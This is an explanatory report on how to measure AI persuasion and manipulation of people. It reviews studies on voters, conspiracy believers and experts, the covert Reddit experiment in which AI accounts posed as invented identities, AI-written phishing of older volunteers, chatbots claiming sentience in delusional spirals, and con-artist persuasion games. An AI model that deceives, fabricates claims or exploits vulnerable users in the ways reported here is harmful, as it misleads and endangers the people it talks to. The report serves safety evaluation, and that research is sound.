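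Researchers should randomly assign each participant a stake, for instance £1, £10 or £50, to see whether the treatment effect shrinks as the stake grows. For pensions, that matters more than the exact size of the effect at any one stake. With 1,000 people at each level, paying everyone would cost £61,000. Carrying out the decisions of a randomly chosen tenth would cut this to about £6,100, but a one-in-ten chance of £50 may feel more like £5. Adding a smaller group whose payment is certain could show how much the lottery weakens the stake. If the effect at £50 were half the effect at £1, detecting it equally reliably would take about four times as many people, so most of the sample should go to the highest stake.

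The researchers could make the money feel less like a windfall by having participants earn it in an earlier task and by paying it into their accounts a week before the choice. They could reduce the implied endorsement by telling a random half of participants that nobody has checked the chatbot's advice. They could also let people reverse the decision within two days and consult anyone they like in the meantime, as a real saver can.

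The main safeguard would be to refund all the money participants had lost in the fund, after explaining the study to them. Participants would need to agree beforehand that the researchers might withhold some details until the end, and an ethics committee would need to approve the false claims the model was allowed to make. However, crowdworkers who learn that losses are always refunded will stop treating them as losses in later studies. Researchers could avoid this by making the losses real but small and limiting them to a bonus on top of the normal fee, though this would make the maximum stake much lower.

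A companion study could use real decisions in the target audience, as long as the persuader argued for something beneficial. A chatbot could encourage people close to retirement to check the charges on their actual pension or book a free guidance appointment, and the researchers could record, with permission, who did so. Running the same conversation with crowdworkers who have pensions of their own would let the researchers measure, rather than assume, how well paid participants predict the response of real savers. Even if the two groups responded similarly, the study would not test harmful advice, which people may resist in ways they wouldn't resist good advice.

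## Testing people with firm views or expert knowledge

Even if savers close to retirement responded much like crowdworkers, a retired fund manager might not. She has argued about investment for thirty years and knows enough to defend her opinions. Many of the high-stakes decision-makers in the EU's Code of Practice are probably more like her than like the average panel member.

### Why firm views might shrink an effect, and why they might not

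Someone with a firm view has usually heard the main arguments against it and has answers ready. Evidence she has already taken into account shouldn't change her view further. The view may also be part of her identity, as loyalty to a political party often is, and she could then lose friends by giving it up.

A firm view can shrink the measured change even in a person who weighs new evidence perfectly. The standard rule for updating a belief works with odds instead of percentages:

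new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the belief is false)

People with firm views can give evidence the same weight as undecided people do and still change their ratings less. Suppose a chatbot presents evidence that is three times as likely if a belief is false as if it is true, which cuts the odds of the belief to a third. For someone who is 50% sure, odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 3, or 25%, a drop of 25 points. For someone who is 95% sure, odds of 19 to 1 become 19 to 3, or 86%, a drop of 9 points. Someone who is 99% sure drops by only 2 points. A researcher who looked only at the ratings could mistake the last two for closed-minded people.

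There are also reasons to expect firm believers to move as much as anyone, or more. A chatbot can come up with facts they haven't seen, even about the obscure details their case rests on. People who care about a subject are more likely than a crowdworker with no opinion to read a long reply to the end. Extreme ratings can also change more, since someone who starts at 95 on a scale from 0 to 100 can fall by up to 95 points, compared with 50 for someone who starts in the middle.

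### Conspiracy believers

Conspiracy believers are an obvious group to test because psychologists have often described them as unmoved by evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran the first large test of AI conversation on them in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), with 2,190 participants. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A model then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

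The 20% reduction is relative to the starting belief, so someone who began at 80 on a 0 to 100 scale would end at 64, less sure but still a believer. That is a large effect for a conversation of a few minutes, though it falls far short of persuading people to abandon their theories.

The follow-up paper, *Just the Facts* (2026), changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what produced the effect. The reduction in belief persisted when the researchers disclosed the AI's persuasive goal, framed the exchange as a debate, told the AI to inform instead of persuade, halved the length of its replies, measured belief in another way, or even replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. Believers apparently did respond to evidence, at least when it addressed their own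 reasons.

The disclosure result also weakens one explanation based on demand effects, since announcing the AI's goal made the expected answer more obvious but did not remove the effect. It seems to conflict with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that seeing a chatbot's instructions halved the change in political opinions. But their participants also learned that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, which is a good reason to distrust it. Facts may also be less decisive in an argument about policy than in one about whether an event was staged.

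The first large test recruited its conspiracy believers from a paid panel, which limits how far its result generalizes. Panel members had agreed to fill in surveys for university researchers, and someone who thinks universities are part of the conspiracy would probably not do that. The conspiracy believers a health ministry worries about often rate their belief as firm and also distrust institutions. Recruiting through a panel still reaches people with firm beliefs, but it filters out some of those who distrust institutions.

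The other limit is that the AI was arguing for the better-supported side and had plenty of true counterevidence to use. Someone trying to persuade a saver to buy a worthless fund has no such evidence and has to mislead or make things up. The AI's success at correcting false beliefs therefore doesn't show how easily it could plant a false belief in someone who firmly believes the truth.

### Voters in three national elections

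Party supporters in the last weeks of a campaign are another audience with settled views. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested them before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, named an issue or a personal quality that mattered to them, and explained why. They then talked to an AI that argued for one candidate, chosen at random, and rated their preference again.

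These three experiments included no neutral conversation. The main estimate is the gap between the final ratings of people who talked to opposing AIs, so it adds together the sizes of two opposite effects. Halving it gives the average effect of one AI.

| Election | People in the comparison | Gap between the opposing AIs (95% interval) | Average pull of one AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | 1.4 points |
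| Canada | 766 | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) | 5.0 points |
| Poland | 523 | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) | 5.0 points |

The Canadian and Polish rows cover people whose AI could use facts. Among participants whose AI was told to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. This agrees with the conspiracy experiments about what moves people with settled views. In Poland, the AI arguing for Karol Nawrocki without facts pushed his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. However, the facts didn't have to be right to persuade people. Rand, one of the senior researchers, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that the AIs' claims "aren't necessarily accurate", and in all three countries the AIs supporting the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims.

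Firmer views are a plausible reason for the smaller American effect. Nearly every American voter had known Donald Trump for years and had an opinion of him. A statistical model based mainly on people's starting preferences accounted for 94% of the variation in their final preferences in the United States, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland. Americans mostly ended close to where they began. But the experiments also used different panels and AI models, and American ratings were more spread out to begin with, which by itself raises the percentage. The comparison is therefore consistent with firm views reducing effects, but doesn't establish that they do.

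### Comparing the result with campaign advertising

Press coverage presented the American result as several times the effect of campaign advertising. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, puts the effect of the conversations at 2 to 3 points on the 0 to 100 scale. It also cites an estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

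A shift on a preference scale doesn't necessarily change a vote, since a supporter who slides from 95 to 92 will vote as before. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. After the conversation, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to the pro-Harris AI, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump AI. On this measure the AI's effect is still larger than the figure for advertising, though perhaps only twice as large. Rand, quoted in Scientific American, called the shift "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

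Even that comparison overstates the AI's persuasiveness, because participants were paid to hold the conversation and answered minutes later, without seeing a rival message in between. The review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* shows that a journal referee raised the problem of paid participants.

Participants' beliefs about the AI also matter. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them. According to the study's supplement, however, the researchers in the American experiment told people that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They explained the AI's instructions only afterwards. A voter who receives messages from a rival party's bot would have no such assurance.

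That assurance may have made the AI more persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against common misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. People can evidently protect a view tied to their identity by discrediting the source instead of answering the argument. A test that presents the persuader as neutral removes this defence, which is probably the one partisans use most.

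A persuader may gain less by sounding like the reader's own side than they lose by looking like the other side. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 4,955 Americans, using GPT-4 to write messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and rigged elections in the language of one party or the other. Overall, messages in the voice of the reader's own party did no better than those in the voice of the opposing party. However, readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time, which means many of them can't have felt they were hearing from their own side.

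### Whether opponents are easier to move

AI seems to persuade people most when they initially oppose its position. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found the same pattern on British policy issues. Taken at face value, these results would mean that firm opposition makes people easier to persuade.

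Much of the pattern could come from the scale. Suppose an opponent starts 90 points away from the AI's candidate and moves by 4, while a supporter starts 10 points away and moves by 1. The opponent has moved four times as far, but she has covered about 4% of the distance available to her, compared with 10% for the supporter. Neither measure is the single correct one, and a report that gives only the points moved will make opponents look more persuadable than a report that gives both.

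An AI may change what supporters do even when it barely changes their views, as in the petition study. Supporters have little room to become more supportive, but the pro-Trump AI raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points, and the pro-Harris AI raised Harris supporters' by 2.4. Most of these supporters had already put their likelihood at 100%, so the increase came largely from the minority who hadn't. Each AI had instructions to encourage turnout only among its own candidate's supporters.

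The best evidence on people who start with strong views comes from a smaller experiment in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues sorted 501 people by their initial support for the proposal. Those near either end of the scale talked to an AI that argued against their position or to a control AI, so comparing the two groups gives a proper estimate of the treatment effect.

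| Initial support (0 to 100) | People | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 99 | AI in favour and control AI | 14.8 points towards yes |
| 20 to 80 | 193 | AI in favour and AI against | 22.7 points apart, or about 11 for each AI |
| Above 80 | 209 | AI against and control AI | 5.6 points towards no |

Strong opponents moved at least as far as people in the middle, and strong supporters moved about half as far. Both extreme groups had more than 80 points of room to move, so room can't explain the difference between them. With so few people, though, that difference is on the edge of statistical significance. One guess is that many opponents disliked the proposal without having read much about it, while supporters had looked into the subject, but the experiment didn't measure this.

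The opponents' answers to other questions make it less likely that they were just being agreeable. They moved by 17 points on legalising psychedelics in general, but their view of legalising cannabis hardly changed. People trying to please an AI that favoured one kind of drug reform might also have softened on the other.

These results suggest that researchers shouldn't use a person's position to measure how firmly she holds it. Recruiting equal numbers of certain and uncertain people at each position would separate position from certainty, which selecting people by position alone can't do, even when the positions are extreme. Asking participants how much they have read about the subject would test the guess about the opponents.

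Lin and colleagues looked for other characteristics that predicted a larger shift. The strongest predictor was trust in AI in Canada and age in Poland, where older people shifted less. The researchers chose these analyses after seeing the data, and the strongest predictor differed between countries, so neither finding is secure. If the Polish pattern held elsewhere, a young panel would overstate the effect on people close to retirement.

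### How long the voters' changes lasted

More than a month after the American conversations, 84% of the participants answered again. Lin and colleagues report that slightly more than a third of the original effect remained. They estimated this by relating each person's later change to her immediate change:

change after a month = a + b × immediate change + c × starting preference

b would be 1 if everyone kept their new view and 0 if everyone went back to their old one. The estimate was 0.34, or 0.25 assuming that everyone who dropped out had gone back completely.

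This method counts every change, including any that the AI didn't cause. For example, it would count a participant whose view shifted because writing about immigration made her think harder about it. A high value of b therefore shows that people who changed tended to stay changed, whatever the cause. Measuring the AI's effect after a month requires comparing the two randomly assigned groups again, and by then the gap in candidate preference was about 0.75 points and no longer distinguishable from zero.

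Lin and colleagues reply that comparing small remaining effects in a smaller sample will often miss a real effect, and their simulations support this. The groups still differed by 3 percentage points in intention to vote for Harris, but didn't differ in intention to vote for Trump. The effect on American voters a month later was probably between zero and a third of the original shift, which was already small. The drop in belief among conspiracy believers faded much less, perhaps because nobody was campaigning to restore their old beliefs.

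### The covert experiment on Reddit

All of these believers and voters knew they were in a study. In 2025, University of Zurich researchers tried to avoid that by testing users of r/ChangeMyView without telling them. On this section of Reddit, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. Earlier studies had relied on paid crowdsourced participants, and the researchers gave this as their reason for using a live forum, according to Search Engine Journal's report on their draft paper.

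For four months, AI accounts posing as ordinary users posted 1,783 comments on a Reddit forum. Some claimed invented identities, including a trauma counsellor, a survivor of sexual assault and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, a second AI searched users' profiles so that replies could appeal to them personally. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended.

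According to the draft, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often posters marked a reply as having changed their view. The personalised version did best, with an 18% success rate according to The Decoder. The researchers also reported that no user had voiced a suspicion that an AI wrote the comments.

The moderators complained to the university, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), and the faculty's ethics committee issued a formal warning. Reddit announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, which the university described as their own decision in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The anonymous draft has therefore not been through a journal's review.

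Its figures would be weak evidence even if it had, mainly because of how it compared the AI with humans. If "six times" refers to the 18% version, human comments succeeded about 3% of the time. But a post on a busy forum can attract dozens of replies, many of them jokes, questions or repetitions. If every post drew 33 human replies and its author marked one as having changed their mind, the human success rate would be 3% even though every author had been persuaded. A fair test would compare the AI's careful, tailored replies with equally careful human ones, written for posts picked at random from the same pool.

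The false identities create a second problem, because some of the measured success may have come from the lies rather than the arguments. A claim to have survived an assault is a kind of evidence, and few people would argue with it. Human commenters who told the truth about themselves did not have this advantage.

The audience was also less typical than "unpaid and unaware" suggests. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to change their minds, and the forum's custom is to reward those who do. A user might reward a reply for adding one good point while keeping most of her original view. The experiment removed the fee and the visible researcher, but it tested a community that expects its members to be persuadable. A developer can learn very little from it about partisans who don't want to hear the other side.

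Researchers can get most of the benefit with participants' consent. A forum's moderators could invite members to join a study in which an AI will write some of the replies to their posts at some point over the next six months. The researchers would randomly assign each new post from a volunteer to receive an extra reply from the AI, one from a skilled human, or none. They could ask for the author's view privately a week later, as well as counting public marks. Volunteers would know that an AI might be present, but after several weeks they would probably stop thinking about it with every reply. The ethics committee in Zurich has said that it will coordinate with online communities before approving such experiments, so this would be the natural design there.

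### Experts as the people being persuaded

In reports that AI "beats experts" at persuasion, the experts are the ones doing the persuading, such as the political consultants whose messages Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues compared with GPT-4's. These reports don't show whether an AI could change a doctor's mind about a diagnosis or a fund manager's mind about a fund.

The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have given clinicians wrong advice from an AI and measured how much their accuracy fell. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a model that was deliberately biased, for example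 towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone over 80.

Experience seems to protect experts only partly from wrong AI advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Radiologists at every experience level got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%. The groups were small, and some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read anyway, but a drop that large among specialists doing their own job is hard to dismiss.

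These studies mostly measured whether people followed advice, which is different from being persuaded. A radiologist may accept a suggestion because she thinks the machine is usually right and she has no time to argue, without coming to see the image differently. Jabbour and colleagues' results point that way, because their clinicians responded to the biased model's answer and the reasons offered for it made little difference. The model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points for clinicians who also saw one, in the form of highlighted areas on the patient's X-ray. The difference was not significant.

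A simple measure of how far someone follows advice is the share of the distance she moves towards it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%, an AI estimates 80%, and she revises her estimate to 50%. She has given the advice a weight of 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. If other doctors who start at 30% receive the same figure with a page of arguments and move to 56% on average, the weight rises to 0.52. The arguments account for 6 points of the change, and deference to the AI accounts for the other 20. Without testing the figure alone, a researcher would have attributed all 26 points to persuasion.

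If the doctor is only deferring to the tool, its influence should end when she learns that it is unreliable or when it is switched off. If she has been persuaded that a certain sign indicates pneumonia, she will carry that belief to her next patient and may teach it to her students. Researchers can look for this lasting effect by giving the same doctors similar cases a week later with no AI. The lasting effect matters more to a regulator worried about manipulation of decision-makers, while deference is harmful enough to concern one worried about accidents in hospitals.

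Researchers designing such a test have to define expertise by the question rather than by profession. A surgeon is an expert on whether to operate but may know less about pensions than the average crowdworker. Panels let researchers select people who say they work in health care, but this will bring in receptionists as well as surgeons. A short knowledge test on the topic before the conversation is a better filter, provided participants can't look up the answers.

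Experts are scarce and expensive, so the study will usually be small. Researchers can get more information from the same people by having each expert judge many cases, randomly assigning right advice, wrong advice or none to each case, and comparing each expert's judgments across the three conditions. But the experts may notice the errors and become suspicious, as the quiz takers did with Claude's false claims. Keeping wrong advice rare would preserve their trust and better match the situation in which real experts are most vulnerable, when a tool that has been right for months is wrong.

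## Estimating effects on vulnerable people without harming them

In a persuasion test, a person is vulnerable if their circumstances make the persuader's effect on them unusually large or unusually damaging. Old age, distress, isolation, little knowledge of the subject and dependence on the AI system can all do this, but most of them vary with the moment or the topic. A 55-year-old saver may normally see through a slanted chatbot. But in the month after the death of her husband, who managed the family's money, she is grieving, knows little about the decision and has lost the person she would have asked for advice. A researcher who defined vulnerability as being over 70 would miss her and include many 75-year-olds who are harder to fool than most crowdworkers.

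Researchers can briefly create some of these circumstances in healthy adults. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot, and some learned the right answer after each conversation. Those participants followed an always-right chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Among participants who got no feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. A saver taking pension advice is in much the same position as the participants without feedback, whatever her age or education.

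### How an average hides a small group

Suppose a chatbot raises the share of people who move their savings into a risky fund by 2 percentage points among 95% of the audience and by 30 points among the other 5%, who are vulnerable.

average effect = 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4 pp

In an audience of a million, the chatbot would persuade 15,000 of the 50,000 vulnerable people, almost as many as the 19,000 it would persuade among everyone else. A developer who saw only the overall rate of 3.4 percent might conclude that the chatbot is a weak persuader.

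A researcher can look for this with a subgroup analysis, which calculates the treatment effect separately within each group. Here, that means comparing vulnerable people who talked to the chatbot with vulnerable people who didn't. A sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 vulnerable people, 25 in each condition. If roughly half of people move their savings, the 95% margin of error on the effect among those 50 is about plus or minus 28 points, and the study would miss a true effect of 30 points about four times in ten. The margin for the whole sample is about 6 points, so an average effect of 3.4 points wouldn't differ significantly from zero either, and the researcher could easily report that the chatbot had no detectable effect.

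| Vulnerable people in the sample | Margin of error on their effect | Size of an ordinary sample containing that many |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±28 pp | 1,000 |
| 200 | ±14 pp | 4,000 |
| 400 | ±10 pp | 8,000 |

Oversampling vulnerable people is cheaper than running 8,000 conversations. The researcher would give a large panel a one-minute screening survey, then recruit 400 vulnerable people and 600 others for the full study. Weighting the two groups' effects by 5% and 95% gives the average for the target audience. The average's margin of error grows from about 6 points to just under 8, which is worth accepting for a usable estimate in the group that matters most.

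Finding a significant effect in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The researcher has to test the difference itself, which she can estimate less precisely than either effect alone. She should also choose the groups in advance, because if she tries 20 unrelated characteristics, none of which makes any difference, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks significant.

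### What existing studies show about age, education and trust in AI

Few studies of AI persuasion include enough vulnerable people for this kind of analysis. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception for age. In it, 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 judged whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, then saw an argument from ChatGPT for the opposite view. About a third reversed their judgment. The older group tended to reverse more often, and when the sacrifice meant pulling a switch, their ratings also moved significantly further. When it meant pushing a man off a footbridge, older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to adopt ChatGPT's view.

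The older participants came from a pool originally drawn at random from a residents' register, so they were probably more typical of older people than a paid panel would be. But none had a history of dementia, and the analyses were exploratory. The study could reliably detect only an odds ratio of about 3.45 or more, such as a difference between 50% and 78%. Everyone also saw a counterargument, so some of the reversals may have been second thoughts that ChatGPT didn't cause.

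Other results on age point the opposite way. Older voters shifted less in the Polish election experiment, and in *When AI Persuades* (2026), older and graduate-educated users were more sceptical of misleading AI explanations. Those older users relied more on what they already knew, which may explain the conflict, since prior knowledge is little help with a trolley dilemma.

Most of the data on education don't show whether it affects how much AI changes people's answers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), the odds ratios linking education to successful persuasion were 1.20, 1.09 and 0.91 in three scenarios, none clearly different from 1. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) also found no significant coefficient for education or for trust in AI. Coefficients like these show whether educated people tended to give different answers overall, but not whether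 the AI changed their answers more or less than other people's. The average effects in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* held up when the researchers adjusted for age and education, but the effects at ages 25 and 75 could still differ greatly.

General trust in AI didn't predict who reversed their judgment in Tamura and colleagues' study. Such null results may occur because questionnaires combine attitudes that have opposite effects. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), emotional trust in the chatbot and trust in its competence predicted changes of opinion in opposite directions, with standardised coefficients of −0.200 and 0.196. A score that added the two could show no relationship with opinion change.

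How people think about a question seems to predict their susceptibility to persuasion better than their demographics do. Tamura and colleagues found that people were more likely to reverse their first judgment if they had been less confident in it or had found it harder to make. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion best. A researcher choosing whom to oversample would therefore do better to screen for uncertainty about the decision than for age alone.

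### Older volunteers and AI-written scam emails

Heiding and Lermen (2025) ran the most direct test on a group usually considered vulnerable, with help from Reuters journalists, and reported it in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* They recruited 108 older volunteers through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in northern California. According to the Reuters report reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), the volunteers were unpaid and gave informed consent to a behavioural study on emails, which an ethics board had approved.

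Each volunteer received one to three AI-written scam emails, 268 in all, with a link that recorded clicks. Anyone who clicked went straight to a page explaining the study. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, and the study collected no money or bank details from them.

With only 108 people, the true click rate among similar volunteers could plausibly be between about 6% and 18%. Heiding and Lermen describe those who clicked as "compromised", but a click is just the first step towards a loss. Some of the twelve might have closed the page when asked for a card number.

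The larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. The researchers sent no human-written scams or harmless emails to other volunteers, and they tested no younger people. The 11% click rate is therefore not a treatment effect, and it can't show that AI made the emails more persuasive or that older people are easier to deceive. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier study, did include comparisons. Its control emails drew clicks from 12% of recipients, while AI-written and expert-written emails each drew 54%. The similarity between 11% and 12% may be a coincidence, since the people and emails were different, but it illustrates why a click rate is hard to interpret without a control group.

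Heiding and Lermen suspect their figure is too low, because people who know they are in a study on emails, and then receive several within a few days, may be more careful than usual. Members of a computer club are probably also more used to suspicious emails than older people who live alone and rarely go online. On the other hand, volunteers expecting emails from a study may have opened messages they would normally have ignored. One of those who clicked was an 85-year-old retired physician. Despite his education, he had also recently come close to losing money in a real scam, which failed because his bank declined the payment.

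A better version would randomly assign each volunteer to receive an AI-written scam, a human-written scam or a harmless message with a link. Also recruiting younger members of similar clubs would show whether responses to the three messages differed more among older people.

### Mild outcomes, field tests and real conversations

The EU's AI Act bans AI practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and experiments with mild, reversible outcomes fall well short of that. Even after tests of small, apparent harms, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they understood what had been false. They leave manipulation of vulnerable populations to future work. Passing the quiz might not be enough for a frightened or confused participant, because people can understand that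 a claim was invented and still feel anxious about it.

Researchers can still use mild outcomes to learn which circumstances make people easier to persuade. In the public policy task, participants weren't allowed to leave the browser window, in case they looked up the invented charities. This also briefly cut them off from a second opinion. A researcher could let a randomly chosen half of participants consult a friend or a search engine, to measure how much isolation increases the effect without recruiting lonely people.

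A field test with participants' consent comes closer to ordinary life. Older people could agree to receive occasional test messages over six months without knowing when they will arrive. But the people who sign up are likely to be confident and well connected, and people too isolated to hear about the study can't join. A low click rate among volunteers would therefore be weak evidence that the people who most need protection are safe.

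Case reports start from people who have already come to harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 users who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The researchers found many of the users through a support group and others through news stories. The logs show what such conversations look like, but not how common they are or whether the users would have become ill without the chatbots.

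*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on transcripts from 18 such users. The researchers gave each model a real conversation up to a certain message and scored its next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added. This suggests that short tests can miss failures that develop over many messages. The method uses real distress without exposing anyone to new risk, but the users never saw the new replies, so it measures the models' behavior and not its effect on people.

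Usage logs cover far more people. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by a company that employs several of them. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 and found suicidal or self-harm content in only six. Even on an app designed for people in distress, then, a log has to be very large to contain many crises. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) also found people turning to AI in a crisis, and users with strong support from others appeared more often than those whose support had collapsed. This is a reason not to assume that only isolated people are at risk, although people with good support may simply be more numerous.

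Logs also lack a randomly assigned comparison group. If people who talk to a chatbot every night are lonelier than those who don't, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or they may have started using it because they were already lonely.

### Simulated users in distress

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, compared simulated conversations with real counselling transcripts. They took 240 profiles from an American health survey, split equally among people with low, moderate and serious distress. A Claude model played each person in a conversation with a GPT model acting as a supportive chatbot.

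The simulated users revealed an average of 9.03 out of 21 possible personal details, almost the same as the real clients' average of 9.11. But they revealed different details, with significant differences on 17 of the 21.

| Detail revealed | Simulated conversations | Real counselling |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% |
| Current or past mental health condition | 98% | 58% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
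| Education | 28% | 60% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |

The simulated users' emotions also varied far less between messages. Both differences could distort a persuasion test. A chatbot that becomes careful when someone mentions depression will look safer with simulated users, who nearly always mention it, than with real people, who often don't. A persuader that exploits low moments may have none to use if the simulated user's mood hardly changes.

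Some of the gap may arise because the real clients were talking to human counsellors. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test that uses simulated users at risk of suicide, notes that people are usually more direct with chatbots than with therapists, and that there is no agreement on what a realistic conversation should look like.

Expert ratings are another way to judge realism, but they vary considerably. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians' judgments of simulated users' suicide risk matched the intended level in 71.6% of ratings, and the clinicians found the users' communication only "somewhat realistic". In *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees gave a newer simulator 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity. Each rater had written the profile of the patient being simulated, so a high score shows that the simulator matched a professional's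 idea of a patient. Real people can communicate in ways that are harder to imagine. One Ash user referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours, which the app's safety classifier missed when the user wrote only in the code.

Simulations also tend to leave out the hardest cases. The ten simulated users in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) included no young people, and the paper warns that models may fail to capture the shame of someone seeking help. The simulator in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) doesn't generate crises, for safety and ethical reasons. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) moves 30 simulated people along preset paths of distress that aren't meant to reproduce how real distress rises and falls.

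None of these comparisons measures whether simulated and real vulnerable people change their minds by similar amounts. Checking that would require knowing how much real people in acute distress change their minds when a chatbot tries to mislead them, which is the experiment the simulation was supposed to replace. There is little reason to assume the two would match well. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* ran the same task on both simulated patients and real participants, and the simulated patients' results only weakly predicted how well the real participants did.

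### What ethics boards allow

Ethics boards review research on people before it starts, and they generally expect participants to know enough to give meaningful consent, to be free to leave, and to face only risks that the study's likely benefits justify. Persuasion tests make the first requirement hard to meet, because participants who know exactly what the persuader will do may respond differently. Researchers usually disclose only part of the design. The consent form in Jones and colleagues' first experiment said the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation afterwards. The older volunteers knew they were in a study on emails, but not that some of the emails would be scams.

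That compromise is much harder to defend for someone with advanced dementia or acute psychosis, who may not understand the consent form or the explanation at the end. Researchers are cautious about people in crisis even when the chatbot is meant to help them. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* tested its chatbot on simulated scenarios instead of such patients for ethical reasons. *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor* had doctors and psychologists at a Swiss psychiatric clinic play the patients. A study of a chatbot designed to mislead people in the same condition would have a far weaker case for approval.

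Researchers can more easily justify testing a protection than testing the harm itself. A bank could invite older customers to join a trial, delay large transfers to new recipients by one day for a random half of them, and compare the two groups' losses to fraud. The difference would show how much harm the delay prevents, and the total harm must be at least that large. The trial would be ethical only if nobody yet knew whether the delay helped, since delaying an urgent payment could cost a customer money.

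Several of the most important questions still have no direct experimental answer because ethics boards are unlikely to approve the experiments. These include whether months of conversation with a companion chatbot could lead a lonely person to hand over her savings, whether a persuasive model can deepen a delusion or suicidal thoughts in someone already ill, and how children respond to sustained manipulation. Developers therefore have to assume a range of effects. If 5% of a million users are vulnerable, an effect of 5 percentage points would harm 2,500 people and an effect of 50 points would harm 25,000. We can't yet tell from case reports and simulations which is closer.

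## Building a simulated persuadee and reading its score

A researcher who simulates a saver has to supply the doubts a real saver would bring to the conversation. The researcher decides which model plays the saver, how it should behave, how long it has to listen and what counts as giving in. Each decision can change which persuader looks most dangerous.

Two games from OpenAI illustrate these decisions. In the versions described in the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, GPT-4o plays the persuadee. In MakeMePay, OpenAI tells the persuader that it is a successful con artist and tells the persuadee that it has just received $100 and should use the money rationally. They talk, and the persuadee can hand over any amount. In MakeMeSay, the persuader gets a codeword, such as "crate", and has to get the persuadee to say it in conversation. The persuadee learns about the game only at the end, when it has to guess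 the word. The persuader wins if the persuadee said the word first and can't identify it.
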